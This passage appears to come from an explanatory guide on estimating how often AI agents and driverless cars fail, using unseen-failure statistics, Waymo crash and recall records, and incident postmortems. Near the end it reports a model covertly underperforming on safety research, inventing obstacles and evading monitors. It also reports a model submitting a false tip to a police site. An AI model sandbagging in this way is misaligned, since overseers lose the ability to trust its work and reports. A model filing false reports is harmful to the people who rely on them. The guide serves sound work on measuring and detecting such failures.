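If the 200 failures came from 10,000 requests, the chance that the next *request* fails in a new way is 12 in 10,000. If the shop fixed all 30 known kinds of failure perfectly, it could expect about 12 failures in the next 10,000 requests instead of 200, all of new kinds.

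The estimate is useful even when tests find no failures, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. The shop could sort successful runs by the sequence of tools the agent used. If 5,000 test requests produce no failures and ten sequences occur only once, the next request has about a 0.2% chance of bringing something new. A failure would be something new, so its estimated chance is at most 0.2%.

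### How many kinds are missing

The *Chao1* estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds:

S = kinds seen so far + f1² / (2 × f2)

where f2 is the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. For the shop this gives 30 + 144/12 = 42, so at least 12 kinds are probably still missing.

The formula estimates how rare the rare kinds of failure are from the number of kinds that occurred once and the number that occurred twice. If every rare kind occurs μ times on average in 200 failures, the numbers of kinds that occur zero, one and two times should be in the ratio 1 : μ : μ²/2. The shop's counts of 12 and 6 imply that μ is 1, so the number of unseen kinds should equal the number seen once, which is 12. On the same assumption, another 200 failures would reveal seven or eight of the unseen kinds, and the chance that the next failure is of a new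 kind would fall to about 2%.

If some rare kinds of failure are much rarer than others, there are more unseen kinds than the formula estimates, which is why Chao1 is a lower bound. The shop's counts would be the same even if there were a thousand more kinds that each caused one failure in ten million.

Both estimates depend on how the shop sorts failures into kinds. If an employee decides that two of the twelve one-off failures are the same kind, f1 falls to 10 and f2 rises to 7. The estimated total then drops from 42 to 36, and the chance of a new kind drops from 6% to 5%.

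They also assume that failures are independent draws from an unchanging mix. An outage that causes 40 identical failures in one afternoon is closer to one event than to 40, and counting it as 40 would make the record look more complete than it is. The shop must also notice its failures. Customers who receive too much money seldom complain, so the kinds of failure that overpay them could all be missing from the record, however long it gets.

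The estimate is least reliable when people start using the system differently. If the shop collected its failures in summer, they can't show what will go wrong in January, when people return gifts that somebody else bought and the identity check has to handle customers who never placed an order. The 6% figure would still be a fair estimate for another summer, but the chance of a new kind of failure in January could be several times higher.

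### A catalogue that reaches 100%

Pitre and colleagues checked how many failed debates they would have needed to find their 26 finer labels. They drew random samples from all 3,211, repeated each draw ten times, and counted the labels that appeared.

| Failed debates sampled | Share of the 26 labels found | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 21.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 23.9 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 24.8 |
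| 2,000 | 99.2% | 25.8 |
| 3,211 | 100% | 26 |

Fifty debates were also enough to find all six broad categories. One or two days of reading can therefore teach a team a lot about the main ways its agents fail. The last few labels take longer to find because they are rare. Agents refused to revise their positions in five debates and were sycophantic in only one, so a random sample of 2,000 debates would miss sycophancy 38% of the time.

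The last row had to reach 100% because the labels came from these same 3,211 debates, so it can't show whether there are failures outside the catalogue. A study of only 500 debates that found 25 labels would have produced a similar curve, also ending at 100%.

A Good–Turing estimate can't support the conclusion here. If each label is counted once per debate, the catalogue contains about 13,500 assignments, and only one label occurs exactly once. Good–Turing would therefore put the chance that the next assignment needs a new label below 1 in 10,000. But the instructions for consolidating the catalogue ruled out keeping tiny one-off labels, which removed the evidence the estimate depends on. The people who had described errors in their own words also found some that fitted none of the finer labels. The shop should therefore count its one-off failures before it consolidates its list.

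### Faults that show once in 5,000 years

Unseen failure modes may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how often they occur. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often faults in the company's software caused problems for customers. The rates varied enormously, and about a third of the faults were so rare that a single customer could expect to encounter each one only once in about 5,000 years. Most of the benefit of repairs came from fixing a few frequent faults, which customers found early. Adams concluded that when a fault was found late, a typical customer should usually wait for a problem before installing the fix, since the fix could introduce new faults.

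Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, of which 20 each cause a failure once in five years and 980 each cause one once in 5,000 years. A customer would have about 4.2 failures a year, and repairing the 20 frequent faults would prevent 95% of those failures. But if 10,000 customers use the program, the 980 rare faults would still cause a total of almost 2,000 failures a year.

Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, used a similar contrast to argue that test driving may not be enough. He imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, one with 100 kinds of surprise and the other with 100,000. Both drive a billion test miles, and engineers try to fix everything that comes up. In the table, the one-off counts and the chance of a new kind of surprise follow from his figures.

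| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur during the test | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | almost zero | about 99% |
| Miles between surprises after perfect repairs | billions | 1.01 million |

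The second company would have made about 1,000 repairs and gained almost nothing. Koopman calls a distribution with so many rare events *heavy-tailed*. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing the failures that occur.

The two cars have the same failure rate before and during the test, but their records look very different. A company could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which of the two its own car resembles. The estimate also depends on how engineers label incidents. If they give every incident its own description, nearly every kind will occur once, and any record will look like the second car's.

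Koopman's example doesn't show that real driving has such a heavy tail, and his slide put a question mark after the phrase. His later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* bases its argument on how many ways ordinary things can combine. If a pedestrian is leaning on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Both scenes consist of a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which would be in any decent training set.

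Koopman also notes that repairs can fail, citing a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He thinks companies are unlikely to remove enough rare problems through training in the foreseeable future, and that they already rely on remote assistants to handle the rest. An assistant can deal with a situation nobody has listed, but only if the car detects that it needs help. Koopman considers this hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

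### A bound that needs only the number of faults

Nobody knows how rare a system's remaining faults are, but engineers can still calculate an upper limit on the damage those faults can do. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived such a limit in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996). They assume that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, that engineers repair a fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, and that a repair doesn't affect the other faults.

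Take a fault that causes λ failures an hour. The chance that it has not shown after t hours of use, and so is still in the program, is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

λ × e^(−λt)

A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly repaired it, and a very rare fault contributes little because it hardly ever shows. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero. This gives e^(−λt) × (1 − λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t. The most damaging fault is one that shows, on average, once in exactly the time the program has been in use. Its contribution is 1/(e × t), and no fault can contribute more. With N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

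N / (e × t)

A program that starts with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours has an expected failure rate of at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000) = 0.0037 failures an hour, or about one failure every 272 hours.

| How often the fault shows | Chance it remains after 10,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 36.8% | 36.8 |
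| Once in 1,000,000 hours | 99.0% | 0.99 |

The program reaches the bound only if each of the 100 faults shows up, on average, once in 10,000 hours. The rates of real faults vary widely, so the bound is usually too pessimistic. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

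The bound also shows how slowly repairs help in Koopman's second example, which has 100,000 kinds of surprise. The surprise rate reaches the bound after 100 billion miles. By then the engineers would have repaired 63% of the kinds, but the car would still meet a surprise every 2.7 million miles, compared with every million at the start.

### When repairs are imperfect

Engineers often need to see a failure several times before they can find its cause. If each fault causes d failures before they repair it, Bishop and Bloomfield multiply the bound by d. With d = 3, the program in the example could fail as often as 0.011 times an hour, or once in about 91 hours.

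A repair that adds a new fault does more harm in the short run, because the new fault has had little time to cause a failure and be found. If engineers add one after 9,900 hours, its bound at 10,000 hours is 1/(e × 100), or 0.0037 failures an hour, the same as the bound for all 100 original faults. After another 10,000 hours it falls to about 0.00004. An occasional bad repair therefore makes little difference in the long run, but if every repair adds one new fault on average, the faults never run out and the bound is useless.

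The theory assumes that a repair changes nothing else, and repairs to AI systems are especially likely to violate that assumption. If the shop fixes one mistake by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, the agent's behaviour may change on thousands of unrelated requests. The 10,000 hours of earlier use would then be much weaker evidence of how the new version will behave. A fix outside the model, such as a cap on refunds in the payment software, comes closer to meeting the assumption.

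A change in use can similarly push the failure rate above the bound. When people start to use a part of the program that nobody has used before, they can trigger faults that previously had no chance to cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to hold again once every kind of use has had enough time.

Bishop and Bloomfield's evidence broadly supports their lower bound on the time between failures. In an experiment with 31 known faults and random tests, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound. The only one far below it came from a fault that a repair had introduced. Records from a telephone switch showed an average time between failures of more than ten times the bound in some periods, but the average dropped when engineers installed switches at new sites. These comparisons are somewhat generous, because nobody knew how many faults the switch and two other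 systems contained, and Bishop and Bloomfield assumed about 1.5 times the number already found.

Needing N is the main practical difficulty. The shop can't use its Chao1 figure of 42 as N, because Chao1 estimates the smallest plausible number of kinds, and a safe limit on the failure rate requires the largest.

### Simulating real use before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to find new kinds of failure in a model before customers do. The company takes a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, removes the identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Other models then read the replies, look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds.

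The method would have caught one new kind of failure, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and an audit after release found none. This evidence is limited because it includes only one new kind of failure, and that one was fairly common. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure just below that threshold could still occur about 3,000 times a day.

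Predicted rates for known misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the calculator trick, which occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering could reduce.

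More serious failures may be much rarer. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, but this requires some idea of which conversations are risky.

### Extrapolating from near misses

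*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attempt to forecast failures that a test hasn't produced. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible words, or estimate it by repeating the query hundreds of times.

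Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it often follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 test requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of making the refund agent pay a stranger, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and according to the formula, every further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by a third of its current size.

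| Requests | Exponent | Chance of failure on the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The shop would probably see no such payment in 1,000 test requests, but judging by the trend, at least one of the next million requests is likely to be dangerous. Many small risks can also add up even if no single request is dangerous. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

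Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on queries asking models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 3,000). The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

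The largest test covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the forecast used, and the queries always came from the same source. Real users can change their habits, and attackers can adapt to the model.

The method did less well in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts labelled toxic in a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is unlikely to be chance, because the usual way of fitting the line tends to make forecasts slightly too high.

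A forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. In one experiment, users tried to make a model reveal a secret password, and 0.32% of the prompts were much more effective attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks 87% of the time, while 891 prompts in deployment almost always contain at least one. When the test contains none, a forecast based on a line fitted to its prompts doesn't account for these attacks, even if the line fits well.

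Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model so that its risks on rare inputs follow the line more closely. The retraining cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. The retraining requires examples of the rare inputs, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

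The shop can at least estimate how much its test leaves out. Suppose it sorts 1,000 randomly chosen test requests by what the customer wants and finds that 30 kinds of request occur only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 3% of future requests will be of a kind the test didn't include, and a line fitted to the test results may not hold for them.

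## Counting failures in real deployments

Even a good test leaves out some kinds of request, so the shop also has to count its agent's failures in real use. Suppose it finds 40 wrong refunds among 10,000 requests in June and 60 among 20,000 in July. The count rose by half, but the failure rate fell from 40 to 30 per 10,000. The same has happened with Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis. Accidents involving its cars tripled in Los Angeles in 2025 as it added vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), while federal data show its crashes per million miles falling.

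### What turns a count into a rate

To get a rate, an analyst divides the count by the *exposure*, the amount of use in which the failures occurred. For cars this is usually miles. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls. The unit should match the opportunities to fail as closely as possible. For example, a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. If a fleet did so 20 times in 10 million miles, the rate per mile would be tiny, but if the fleet had met only 200 stopped buses, it would have illegally passed an alarming one in ten.

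A comparison of failure rates has to define a failure the same way on both sides. Waymo illustrates this with US figures for 2022, when police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash. If that rate were compared with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look about 78% worse.

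The analyst also has to know which version of the system produced each failure. If the shop replaced its model in mid-July, the rate of 30 per 10,000 is an average across two systems and may not be accurate for either. Pan and colleagues treat every retraining or change of policy as a repair, and compare the failure rates before and after it.

Finally, a failure is counted only if somebody notices it. Suppose the agent makes 60 errors in June and employees catch half of them, so the shop counts 30. In July a repair cuts the errors to 40, but a new audit catches 90% of them, so the shop counts 36. The shop could easily conclude that the repair had made things worse.

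### Incident databases and reporting duties

Incident databases collect published accounts of AI failures. Pan and colleagues consider these accounts useful for studying causes and finding similar cases, but not for estimating failure rates, because they don't include exposure, meaning how much each system was used. If a database held 30 accounts of failures by one chatbot and three by another, the first chatbot might have a hundred times as many users. Journalists also prefer strange or harmful failures, so even the proportions of different kinds of failure may be wrong. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish the number of systems in use and the number of task-hours or tool calls. They write that no field record for AI agents yet combines failures with exposure.

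A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, requires companies that run driverless cars in the United States to report crashes. According to Waymo, the order covers any physical contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Police records of human drivers leave out most such minor collisions, so comparing the two sets of reports directly would be biased against driverless cars.

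*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. The researchers had to sort the crash reports before using them, and estimated that only 22% of the crashes were serious enough for a police report. Those crashes involved 89 vehicles from Waymo, 50 from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from other companies. The researchers had mileage only for Waymo, whose cars had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Without mileage for Zoox, its ten crashes could mean either that its cars are safer or that they drove less.

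Under a broader duty in the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These reports will therefore probably provide little data before 2028. Even then, calculating an incident rate will require data on how much people used the systems.

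### What 479 disengagements can show

California's records of automated test drives include mileage and list *disengagements*, in which a car leaves automated mode, often because the test driver takes over. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. The approximate mileages in the table are calculated from their counts and rates.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
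|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, about a seventh of Zoox's.

To find out whether a company's cars were improving, Pan and colleagues assumed that the number of disengagements in month t follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes independent events that happen at a given rate. Its mean is

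miles driven in month t × e^(a + b × t)

where a sets the starting rate and b the trend. If b is negative, the rate per mile falls by the same percentage every month. For Waymo, b was −0.021, which means a fall of 2.1% a month, or about 40% over the two years.

That fall could be luck, depending on how much the monthly counts normally vary. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. If the rate and mileage were constant and the counts followed a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, the count would typically vary by about three, the square root of nine. Real counts often vary more, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. For example, one faulty software release might cause ten disengagements in a week, or a company might move its cars from quiet suburbs to a busy centre.

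Pan and colleagues measured the extra variation by squaring the difference between each month's actual and predicted counts and dividing by the predicted count. A month with nine predicted disengagements and 15 actual ones gives 36/9 = 4. If the Poisson model is right, these values should average about 1, after a small adjustment for the model's fitted parameters. For Waymo the average was 2.03, so the variance was about twice what the model assumes. The standard error of the trend must therefore be multiplied by the square root of 2.03, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016.

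Before this correction, Waymo's trend lay 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline evidence of improvement. Afterwards it lay 1.3 below, and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 19% of the time. The records are compatible with a change over the two years between a fall of roughly 70% and a rise of nearly 30%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response is to keep monitoring and not to report progress. The data also can't show that Waymo's cars did not improve. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the correction.

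A larger standard error allows for the extra variation but doesn't explain it. Pan and colleagues mention clustered months, changes in the fleet and different routes as possible causes. Their monthly totals also don't show differences between individual cars. Disengagements are a weak measure of safety because the counts leave out dangerous driving in which nobody takes over, and a company could lower its count by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

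### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so crashes are a more useful count than disengagements. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 for average human drivers. The taxis had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

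Waymo calculates its margins of error with the Poisson distribution, as Pan and colleagues first did with the disengagements. Overdispersion would hardly matter because the difference is so large. Even if the variance were three times the Poisson value, the 95% range for the reduction would be about 78% to 87%.

The rate for human drivers is less certain. Drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure using NHTSA's estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The company also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

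Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the independent IIHS study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Austin was the one city where Waymo's rate was higher, though that rate is presumably based on few miles. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and count a different kind of crash.

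Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% can't show how its cars compare with people at freeway speeds.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Waymo kept discovering new failure modes in its cars while the injury rate stayed low. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced one to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

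Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. By 17 November every affected car had corrected software, and the company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Other records fit this account less well. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) says schools had reported six cases since May, so some may have happened before the August release. In Austin, cameras on the buses had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, and Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the software update.

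In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations occurred after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Crash reports wouldn't have revealed this failure, since a car that drives past a bus usually hits nothing. NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it had opened its first investigation after a media report of a single incident. By contrast, a mandatory crash report prompted the investigation in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). In the bus case, NHTSA had to reason from miles driven. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already occurred.

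The next failure happened in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo taxi detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

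According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips, updated the software and resumed the trips on 25 June.

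On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from California freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else the same day. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

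Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning officers who direct traffic by hand. The latter followed a collision in May, in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the traffic-control update on 6 November but was still working on the freeway update. The table's counts for these two recalls come from TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

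| Recall | Vehicles | Known events behind it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software update and better closure information |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving for now |
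| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update |

The number of vehicles in a recall is almost useless for estimating how often they failed. Waymo's cars share their software, so a single flooded road led to the recall of 3,791 cars.

### How a low rate fits with a growing list

Most of the failures in these recalls injured nobody, so they don't raise the injury rate. Even if all 13 construction-zone events in April and May had caused an injury, Waymo's rate through June would have been 0.72 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 81% below the human figure. An update published in June (Waymo, 2026), with data through the end of March, also showed 82% fewer injury crashes.

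The list of failure modes would grow even if the total failure rate stayed the same. Suppose a fleet has 50 rare modes that each occur once in 100 million miles on average. Together they cause one failure every two million miles. After 50 million miles, about 20 will have occurred at least once, and after 271 million miles, about 47. If engineers repaired each mode when it first appeared, the failure rate would fall while the list kept growing.

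An average over all miles can also hide a serious risk to a particular group. Road crews meet Waymo's cars only at construction sites, so they gain little from the cars' excellent record at ordinary intersections. The injury rate counts a crash that bruises one person the same as a crash that kills three workers. California's regulator therefore had good reason to act on a single failure mode, particularly one that had come back after a repair.

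It is harder to say whether the June repair helped. Waymo recorded 13 construction-zone events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 closed-lane events in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The two recalls define the events somewhat differently, and without the freeway mileage for both periods, the counts can't show whether the rate fell.

The events also came in clusters. The 13 in spring happened on only three days, and a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead others running the same software. They are therefore closer to three independent events than to 13 for estimating the rate.

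### Three overlapping faults in serving Claude

Companies that run language models can measure exposure easily because their servers log every request, but they can still find it hard to tell which requests went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened the answers of its model Claude in August and September 2025. All three were in the software and servers that run the model, not in the model itself.

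The first fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work across servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

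The share of people affected was much larger than the share of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so the bad answers were concentrated on fewer people than chance would have produced. Those people had a much worse experience than average.

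The second fault was a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers from 25 August. It occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

A repair in August 2025 exposed the third. In December 2024, engineers had found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. When they later fixed what they believed was the root cause, they removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug in the tools that prepare code for the chips. That bug could appear or disappear depending on unrelated operations, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

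Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. As a rough illustration of the noise, suppose a test has 500 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. The standard error of its score is 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of them got wrong answers, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. The test would need almost 16,000 questions for that drop to equal two standard errors, and more if Claude recovered and answered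 some of the misrouted questions correctly.

The 16% peak would have been much easier to detect, but only with a test that ran on the servers handling customers' requests at the right time. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also reverted the faulty changes and switched to a slightly slower but exact method of choosing words.

### Failures found late or not at all

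Users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse, but some failures have no user to complain about them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

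Delays like this make recent counts too low. Suppose the refund agent makes 30 silent errors every month and the shop discovers each one two months later. At the end of June, its records will show 30 errors for April and none for May or June. A manager who had changed the agent's instructions on 1 May would think the change had solved the problem. The shop should instead count each month's errors after the same delay and compare those counts.

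The shop can also estimate how many errors it never finds, most simply by checking a random sample. If employees review 500 of 10,000 refunds and find five wrong, the best estimate is 100 wrong refunds in total, although anything from about 30 to 230 is plausible. If customers have complained about only 30 wrong refunds, they probably report about a third of the errors.

Another way to estimate the total number of failures is to compare two sources of reports. Suppose customers complain about 30 wrong refunds and the accounts department separately finds 40, with 12 on both lists. The department found 12 of the customers' 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all wrong refunds, the total is 100, of which 42 are on neither list. The same comparison would work with Waymo's own monitoring and the cameras on school buses. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to notice the same obvious failures.

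Neither method works if a reviewer can't recognise a failure when looking at it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes such a case. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as a way to make models more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

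Over 1,000 graded items, that difference amounts to about 60 more failures. A reviewer who read one of those runs could easily take it for an honest failure at a hard task, especially since the model also failed most of the items in the other group. OpenAI could measure the difference because it compared averages for similar tasks with different stated purposes. The shop could run a similar check by sending its agent pairs of refund requests that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the customer's name or the department that will read the result, and comparing how many it gets right in each version.

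## Setting a reliability target and showing that it is met

The shop can count failures to learn how often its agent goes wrong, but it still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. That depends on how much harm a failure does, how many requests the agent handles, and whether anyone catches its mistakes before they reach a customer.

### From acceptable harm to a failure rate

Suppose the agent handles a million requests a year, and the shop is willing to accept ten payments to strangers in that time. If nobody checks the payments, the agent may make this mistake at most once in 100,000 requests. If employees review every payment and catch 90% of the wrong ones, it may make the mistake once in 10,000. In general,

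highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable failures ÷ (requests × share of failures that the check misses)

The same shop might accept 1,000 needless refusals a year, because a customer who complains still gets her money. That is a limit of one in 1,000 requests. If the number of requests grows tenfold, both limits must become ten times stricter to keep the total harm the same.

The catch rate matters as much as the agent's own failure rate. If employees grow careless and catch 50% of the wrong payments instead of 90%, five times as many wrong payments reach strangers, even though the agent hasn't changed.

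### Aircraft, safety equipment and websites

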